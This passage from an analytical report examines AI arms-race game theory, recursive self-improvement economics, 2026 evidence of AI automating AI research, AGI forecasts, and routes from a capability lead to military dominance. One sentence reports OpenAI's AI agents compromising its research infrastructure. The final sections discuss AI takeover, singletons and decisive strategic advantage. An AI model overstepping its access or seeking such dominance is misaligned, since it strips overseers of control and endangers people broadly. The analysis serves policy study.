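The probability p is constant in the RAND model, though Abraham and colleagues recognise that it might change as knowledge accumulates. If both countries can foresee a fall in p, cooperation can break down before it happens. Suppose both know that AGI will be so close next year that they will both accelerate, which is worth 50 to each. This year p is still 0.9. Keeping the agreement for now is worth 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 50 = 51, and breaking it is worth 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 50 = 51.6. The threat of a race next year no longer deters either country, because both will race then anyway. By the same reasoning,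 they would have broken the agreement in earlier years too. If neither country knows when the race will start, restraint may last longer.

Income earned before AGI arrives can also change the result. Abraham and colleagues conclude that stable cooperation is possible when AGI is far enough off, provided that mutual restraint earns each country more per round than mutual acceleration does. That condition is doubtful, because countries that develop AI faster will often have better products to sell. At p = 0.9, AGI is ten rounds away on average. If mutual acceleration brings in just one more point per round than mutual restraint, and accelerating alone brings in the same, the extra income breaks the agreement in the example above. Ordinary commercial returns, as well as the prospect of AGI, can therefore keep two countries racing while AGI is still distant.

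A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), gives less reason to expect repetition to help. It starts from a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, and so does adding the possibility of a preemptive strike or of "wonder weapons" that come with AGI. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

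### If only the winner's haste does harm

In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full harm c if either accelerates, even if the careful country wins. This makes sense if the danger comes from the race itself, for example because a country that fears losing starts a war, or if a loser's hurried system can do as much harm as a winner's. It makes less sense if the danger is that people lose control of the first AGI. Abraham and colleagues say that the baseline pace produces a safer kind of AGI, so a victory for the careful country should avoid much of that harm.

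They mention that other assumptions about c could change the game but do not work through the following one. Suppose the countries lose c only if the winner accelerated, and keep A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. A country that accelerates alone now wins, and triggers this loss, with probability 0.7. Its payoff is 76 − 0.7c, compared with 60 for mutual restraint, so the temptation to cheat disappears once c is above about 23, instead of 16 as before. The dilemma therefore covers a wider range of risks.

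The larger change is in how a country should respond to a rival that accelerates. If it holds back, it gets 44 − 0.7c. If it accelerates too, it gets 60 − c. Holding back is better when 0.3c > 16, which means c above about 53. In general, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does if

xc > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

By staying slow, the country keeps a 30% chance that a careful developer will get there first, which it would lose by joining the race. When c is above 53, neither country needs a treaty or any trust in the other to hold back. The original model never gives this result, however large c is.

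The result depends on a careful country having some chance of beating a reckless one. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by someone who teaches philosophy, assumes it has none. In the post's model, holding back means not building superintelligence at all, so a country that builds alone is certain to win. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and each country would lose as much from defeat as it would gain from victory. If one country builds, the other therefore never does better by holding back, but a mutual halt can still be stable. A country gains by breaking the halt only if the probability of disaster is below the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from disaster. This threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad.

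The post replies to the claim that deterrence cannot work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", which would be about right only if disaster were no worse than victory is good. It also points out that how bad losing would be does not affect the threshold, because a country cannot lose to a rival that is not building anything. Fear of losing is therefore no reason to break a complete halt that both sides trust, although it does increase the trust they need. A slowdown like the one in the RAND model is different because somebody still wins, so a country that fears second place has a reason to cheat even if its rival is honest.

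### The suicide region

Investors usually do well to wait for more information before making a risky, irreversible decision. The finance researcher David Tan asked why the United States and China seem to be doing the opposite with AGI. He published his model as *The Suicide Region* in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes that both sides may rationally deploy an AGI even though each expects to lose by doing so.

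The model concerns the end of the race, when deployment is already possible. An AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first and costs I to deploy. It turns out to be safe with probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. If the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI, the payoffs are:

- for the side that deploys, πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the side that waits, −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

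For example, let V be 50, I be 10, π be 0.8 and D be 200. The side that deploys can expect 40 − 40 − 10 = −10, and the side that waits can expect −40. Both lose, but deploying loses less. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs become −50 and −80, and deploying is still better by 30. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which deploying beats waiting but still produces a loss. It runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200, and from 12.5 to 112.5 when D is 400. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deploying a loss at more values of V, but doesn't make waiting the better choice at any of them.

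The pressure to deploy first grows if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a country gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first then seems to lower the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth another 20 when D is 200. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the people who most fear a catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry. Tan therefore doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe, would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

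He considers two ways of changing them. A regulator could make the side that deploys liable for an unsafe AGI. To delay deployment until it is worthwhile for the two sides together, the liability would have to be 2D, or 400 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, though he thinks a smaller sum would still help. Alternatively, the winner could agree in advance to share the prize. In the example, promising the loser about 44% of it would eliminate the suicide region. Raising B in the RAND model works the same way. But it is hard to see who would hold the winner to that promise if AGI gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

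D cancels here because Tan compares deploying an AGI with watching a rival deploy one that is just as dangerous. In the RAND model, a country whose rival has already accelerated has the same two options, and c cancels there too. A large enough c can still make cooperation possible in that model because both countries can also hold back, a possibility Tan leaves out. If both sides in his example waited permanently, each would get 0, which is better than −10. Tan defends the omission by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while he describes one already under way.

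A rival might be willing to wait a little longer even after a race has begun, and in Tan's model safety improves with time. The chance that an AGI is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of progress. If λ is 0.2 per year, eight years of research bring the chance to about 80%, and another four years bring it to about 91%. With V still at 50 and D at 200, those four extra years would raise the expected payoff of deployment from −10 to about +17. Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research, so his result is best read as describing what happens once neither side believes the other will wait.

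### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a much more hopeful conclusion. They argue that if states are sufficiently afraid of losing control of superintelligence, a moratorium on developing it can be in each state's own interest. The paper's assumptions deserve a close look because two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until it could be developed safely.

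Two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing here means developing superintelligence slowly and with perfect safety, so a pausing state can still win. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and none if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to everyone. W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means winner-take-all. The larger the technological uncertainty, σ, the more the outcome depends on luck and the less on who is ahead or who cuts corners.

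In Armstrong's model, a disaster was never worse than the most hated rival's victory. Here C can be any size, and it produces three kinds of outcome when the states are equally capable. If C is low, both race. In a middle range they are in a coordination game, where a mutual pause is stable but so is a mutual race. If C is high enough, pausing is best whatever the rival does. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these boundaries:

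| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is always best if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A mutual pause can therefore hold even in a winner-take-all race if the catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Someone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction would probably put C far above 8.9. Restraint is also easier here when luck matters more, since doubling σ lowers the required C from 8.9 to 2.2.

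A large lead can also result in the leader pausing while the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Subversion then occurs if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and the laggard accepts the danger because it has little to lose. If C is above 3.6, both pause.

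Roussel and colleagues believe the world is moving towards the range in which a moratorium could work, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters by researchers, polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is evidence that concern spread, but not of what value of C any government would use when deciding whether to race, and a government can sign a declaration without slowing down.

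The main disagreement with Tan is over whether a country can reduce the danger by holding back. Tan assumes that it can't, because its rival will immediately deploy something equally dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, because the rival may also pause, and the careful state might win even if the rival races. At W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a pausing state beats an equally capable racing one about 18% of the time. If that chance were zero, C would cancel out of the decision of a state facing a racing rival, just as D does in Tan's model. That state would race however bad the catastrophe, and a moratorium would depend entirely on trust.

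Neither paper offers evidence about how often a careful developer would beat a reckless one. That must depend on how long the safety work takes and how far ahead the careful developer is when the work begins. A country with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and still expect to finish first, but if its lead were only a month, it would have to hope that its rival ran into trouble.

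## How AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a large one

A developer only a month ahead of its nearest rival has little time for extra safety work. But if AI systems take over AI research, the developer with the best systems may make as much progress in that month as it ordinarily would in a year. This is the main reason people give for expecting an early lead to grow.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. I. J. Good thought it would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research, if new ideas become hard enough to find or the work has to wait for something other than intelligence.

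### Three months that become two and a half years

Suppose two developers advance at the same speed, one of them three months ahead. The leader then builds an AI that can do AI research, which makes the leader's progress ten times faster. The follower needs another three months to reach the point at which the leader sped up. By then the leader has made as much further progress as it used to make in thirty months, so its lead has grown from three months to two and a half years, measured at the original pace.

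If the follower speeds up tenfold at that point too, it will cover those thirty months of progress in three months. It will still be as many months behind as it was at the start, but the gap in capability will be ten times as large. If both developers later return to the old pace, that gap will shrink back.

Acceleration alone therefore gives the leader an unusually large advantage for a limited time. To make that advantage permanent, the leader has to use it to do something the follower cannot undo by catching up three months later. Amodei expected that this could be done. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote him as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

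### Effort, resistance and the returns parameter r

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, expressed the speed of an AI's improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to being improved. Once AI supplies most of the effort, the effort grows with the AI's capability. Capability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but by only a fixed amount each year if recalcitrance grows as fast as the effort.

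Bostrom's ratio is a useful way to organise the argument, but nobody knows how to measure either of its terms. Economists have a more measurable version, which descends from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, applied it to AI in a 2025 report called *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system of a given ability. Let F be the research effort. Then

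growth rate of A = F^λ / A^β,

leaving out a constant. The exponent λ says how much additional research effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If research effort doubles, software efficiency can double r times before growth falls back to its earlier rate.

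If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so F rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, λ is greater than β, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows.

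The table shows a race between two developers who follow the same path, one three months behind the other, assuming that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. At the start, the three-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.4 times as efficient as the follower's.

| r | Time for ten doublings | Time for the next doubling | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's after ten doublings |
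|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84 months | 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 60 months | 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 45 months | 3 months | 1.9 times |
| 2 | 20 months | 6 days | 32 times |

A value of r slightly above 1 changes the race rather little, though people often treat r = 1 as the line between safety and an explosion. At r = 1.2, the leader needs almost four years to make its software a thousand times as efficient, and by then it is not quite twice as far along as its rival. At r = 2, a three-month lead becomes overwhelming in less than two years.

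### What the estimates of r are worth

Eth and Davidson concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the plausible range was very wide and extended below 1.

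Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models rely on "residual connections", for example, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power after 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and computing power about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency tripled. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and got an r of about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value could be higher.

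A more basic worry is that the model comes from the study of whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce by thousands. The model sets no limit on how much research can go on at once, so with enough researchers it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes. It also counts researchers but ignores differences in their ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would not achieve much.

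Later models are more detailed, but the details are often guesses. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) complained on LessWrong that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses from five employees of AI companies. The reader thought crude estimates were worth publishing but feared that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. This concern seems fair, and it also applies to the table above. The models are more useful for identifying what the outcome depends on than for predicting it.

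### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers test ideas for improving AI by training models, which takes chips and time. If a million AI systems did this research on the same chips, they may just have to wait longer to run their experiments. Others argue that better researchers would waste fewer experiments, because they could choose more promising ideas, design tests more carefully and learn from small models what would otherwise require large ones.

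Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, plentiful thinking can make up for scarce computing power, and r > 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, computing power limits research progress no matter how much thinking is available. An explosion would then require software improvements to make further improvements easier to find. This effect would have to be so strong that a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

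They estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing power should then buy much more computing power per employee. The four companies did so, and the estimate was 2.58, well within the range that favors an explosion.

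Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of computing power. Frontier models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

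Two reasonable readings of the same 27 observations thus give opposite answers, and the observations are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

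A middle position, with σ equal to 1, still makes an explosion less likely. Extra AI researchers then help only in proportion to the share of research spending that does not go on computing power. Ho and Whitfill put that share at a third, which divides the effective value of r by three and brings all their central estimates below 1. Software alone would set off an explosion only if r exceeded 3.

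Developers' use of computing power suggests that experiments matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger computers, and writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute". He still expects progress to continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. A shortage of chips might prevent a software-only explosion but still allow fast progress, because developers keep buying chips.

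Developers need computing power to benefit from better algorithms, as well as to run the experiments that find them. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. If so, AI researchers could invent excellent methods that do little until someone builds the computers to use them. Developers also have to train a new model before they can benefit from most improvements. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, added this delay to its model and found that it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

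### Bottlenecks other than chips

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiments and examines when AI labour can replace human labour. It treats research as many tasks that must all be done, some of them only by humans. Better technology both makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that need a human. Lower cost alone soon stops helping. If an AI can write and run an experiment but cannot tell which experiments are worth running, a thousand more copies will mostly create more work for the humans who can tell.

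Uneven progress can have a similar effect. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one a thousand times as efficient but cannot improve the other, the total computing power needed falls by slightly less than half, and then the gains stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking its results takes few resources, as when it makes existing code run faster, and less where checking takes many, as when it designs a new kind of model. Some tasks with easily checked results also leave little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

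A spurt could still matter in a race. If it lasts six months and the follower is three months behind, the leader will have a large advantage for part of that time. However, Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills, such as coding and mathematics, than in the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A developer whose AI excelled at improving benchmark scores might therefore not gain much power over anyone.

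### Whether the follower can catch up

The follower knows that something can be done, and it may learn how from employees who change jobs, published papers, or the leader's products. Hanson lists information leaks among the factors that narrow the gap between competitors. Leaks could become more valuable when the leader is moving fast, since a single leaked method might save the follower years of work.

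The leader can respond by keeping its best systems to itself, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool planned to do. Ho and Whitfill point out that companies during a software explosion might concentrate on automating AI research and neglect ordinary products, so that progress could accelerate rapidly before most of the world knew. Followers would then find it harder to copy the leader because they wouldn't know about its advances. But a company that stops improving its products gives up some of the revenue that pays for its chips.

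Chips might matter more than who starts ahead. If computing power limits research, a follower with twice the leader's computing power could overtake it, even if the leader had slightly better software. If the leader also owned the most chips, the same limit would protect its lead.

A leader can also lose time through its own accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. When research is faster, every pause loses more progress, just when a developer has the least idea what its newest systems will do. If research were moving ten times faster, a two-week pause would lose as much progress as once took nearly five months.

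Whether and how soon rivals would speed up after the leader depends on how far behind they are, which a later section examines. If several developers automate research within weeks of one another, the argument for a runaway leader holds only if r is high. But a developer that does so a year before the others could get far ahead even if the acceleration is modest and temporary.

### What AI did for AI research in 2026

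These arguments were almost entirely theoretical until 2026, when two leading developers published figures on the share of their research that AI was doing. Both have commercial reasons to make their systems sound impressive, but they also included figures that make the acceleration look smaller.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

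Estimates of productivity itself are lower, and they vary. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing four times as much with its latest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A METR study that measured the effect found gains of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this too low because the people who gained most from AI were less likely to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project weighed these and other sources and estimated a twofold speed-up in coding.

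Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. This is known as Amdahl's law. It already applies at Anthropic, where human review of all the new code has become a bottleneck.

AI is doing well at running experiments towards a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI. In May 2025 its best model made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 another made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic also gave AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible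 results. The agents closed 97%, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. However, their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and the way of scoring it.

The evidence on research judgement is more mixed. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see the outcomes, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because the researcher had made a mistake in every case, this result doesn't show near-superhuman judgement. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

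OpenAI's account, from September 2026, is similar. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, which OpenAI attributed partly to having more computing power. It warned that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these measures.

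Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a much stronger claim. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He runs a company that can observe its own progress directly, and he used the claim to argue for slowing down, which would not obviously help the company sell its products. The published figures partly support him. They show that AI is doing much more of the work than it was a year earlier, but they don't measure how much sooner new models arrive as a result.

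METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a human. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Progress by this measure is about 1.75 times as fast as it was. But spending on chips rose sharply over the same period, and the measure cannot separate the effect of more chips from the effect of using AI to do the research.

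Some academics were unimpressed by Anthropic's evidence. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, as saying that the big AI companies are all jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that things might or might not speed up, and that he saw no cause for concern. Neither remark explains away the results on experiments, but Giansiracusa is right that additional code is not a scientific advance.

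### Whether progress is feeding on itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help with research for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. To gain one point, a developer must make its software roughly 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort on their estimate of the returns to research. Progress can therefore keep accelerating on its own only if each point gained makes research at least 15% more productive.

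The best figure Cunningham and colleagues could find was a 9% increase in researchers' productivity for each point that AI models gained. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and that of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. The 9% figure assumes that AI gave researchers no help at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. If AI only doubled their productivity, each point added about 4%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough over this period, but was getting stronger.

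The conclusion depends on uncertain estimates that could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that software efficiency triples every year, but one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is a tenfold increase. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so it could understate the current figure if there has been a sharp recent increase of the kind Amodei describes.

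Progress can accelerate below this threshold if the numbers of chips and staff keep growing. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which are used to make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to a fuller version of their model and show that it makes acceleration easier to sustain, though they expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software.

### When AGI might arrive, and how fast progress might become

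Developers and their former employees tend to expect the decisive steps within a few years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation starts from his twofold speed-up, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 it would arrive in spring 2028. The group's full model, with another member's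 estimates, gives a 70% chance that it arrives by January 2030. That member thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

Outside forecasters give much later dates for AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of prediction, put the 50% date at 2047. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century moves the experts' 50% date later, probably to the late 2050s.

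The two groups disagree less than they appear to, because they are predicting different things. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, teaching and management, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Clark and Kokotajlo are predicting AI that can write software or train a model. Someone could consistently expect that AI in 2028 and the panel's AGI in 2045, particularly if narrow skills accelerate first, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

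The forecasts also assume different conditions. The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible, ignoring any attempt to slow it. Its dates would not apply if governments adopted the "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The panel's forecasters could account for laws, public opposition and electricity shortages.

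Real disagreement remains after these adjustments. People inside the companies see unreleased systems and watch their own work change, which is good evidence about AI research but weaker evidence about other jobs. They are also unrepresentative, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join these companies, and investors reward those who predict it. Outsiders are less exposed to these pressures but have sometimes been slow to notice how fast AI was improving. In April and May 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

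Opinions also change with the latest news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, nearly all of whom either kept their dates or moved them later in 2025. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The panel answered its questions before the summer when Amodei thinks progress sped up, so its next forecasts may be earlier too.

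Forecasts of explosive progress are scarcer than forecasts of AGI. In August 2025, METR asked a small group of experts and superforecasters whether the growth rate of "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They made these estimates before nearly all the evidence from 2026 was available.

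How soon a lead can grow depends more on when AI can do AI research than on when it can do every office job. If the developers are right about their own field, one of them could begin to pull away from its rivals before 2030, with systems that still fall well short of the panel's definition of AGI. A government that assumes it has decades before this happens, because the panel's median date for AGI is 2050, could therefore be wrong.

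## How a capability lead could become military and political dominance

A developer whose AI improves faster than anyone else's would gain power over other people only if it or its government turned that AI into something rivals could not resist, such as new weapons or control of their computers. Many people in the race assume that this will be easy once AI is good enough. Several scholars of war who have looked at the question doubt it, mainly because of nuclear weapons.

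### What makes an advantage decisive

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as the leading project or AI having "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Military superiority is a much lower standard, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out in a 2026 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours. The United States has about 15 times Russia's economic output and far better conventional forces, but it has little leverage over Russia on the issues Russia cares about most. Deterrence is also a lower standard, because it requires only the ability to make an attack not worth launching. North Korea can deter an invasion but can't dominate anybody. The advantage needed for world domination also depends on the opposition. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, technology that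 would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

A capability lead could produce a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. States could also create a singleton without conquest, by agreeing to a world government. A singleton would not have to be a tyranny, since it might forbid a few dangerous technologies and leave everything else alone.

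An actor with the means to dominate the world might be too cautious or too ethical to try. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thought that many of the reasons people hold back would not apply to an AI. One such reason is that people are reluctant to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has "plausible political will" as well as the ability to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. On this definition, a disease that killed 99% of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never release it. The definition is sensible for predicting what a particular government will do, but that government's rivals have to use Bostrom's version, which doesn't require political will,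 because they can't count on the next government being equally restrained.

### Routes from better AI to military power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for the military value of superintelligence in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a year or two could then mean complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast. He mentions several ways this could happen, which depend on quite different conditions.

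An attack on a rival's computers needs the least new hardware. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony based on a RAND paper he wrote with Joel Predd, Mitre (2025) asked US senators to imagine a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers. It might enable a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind. To paralyse a rival's armed forces this way, the attacker has to find flaws in many separate networks, get inside, stay there unnoticed, disable everything at once, and then win before the victim repairs the damage. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that disabling a command system gives only a temporary advantage unless a physical attack or the overthrow of the government follows.

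Militaries also "air-gap" some of their most important systems, keeping them physically separate from outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AGI would have no reliable way to cross an air gap. The Stuxnet malware did reach isolated Iranian centrifuges, but only after long preparation against a single known target. Weisiger adds that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has had strong reasons to try. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an AGI in this scenario would be a far better attacker than any Russia employs.

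Aschenbrenner's favourite comparison for the effect of faster weapons research is the Gulf War of 1991. He puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence produced decades of progress in a year or two, a short lead might give a similar advantage.

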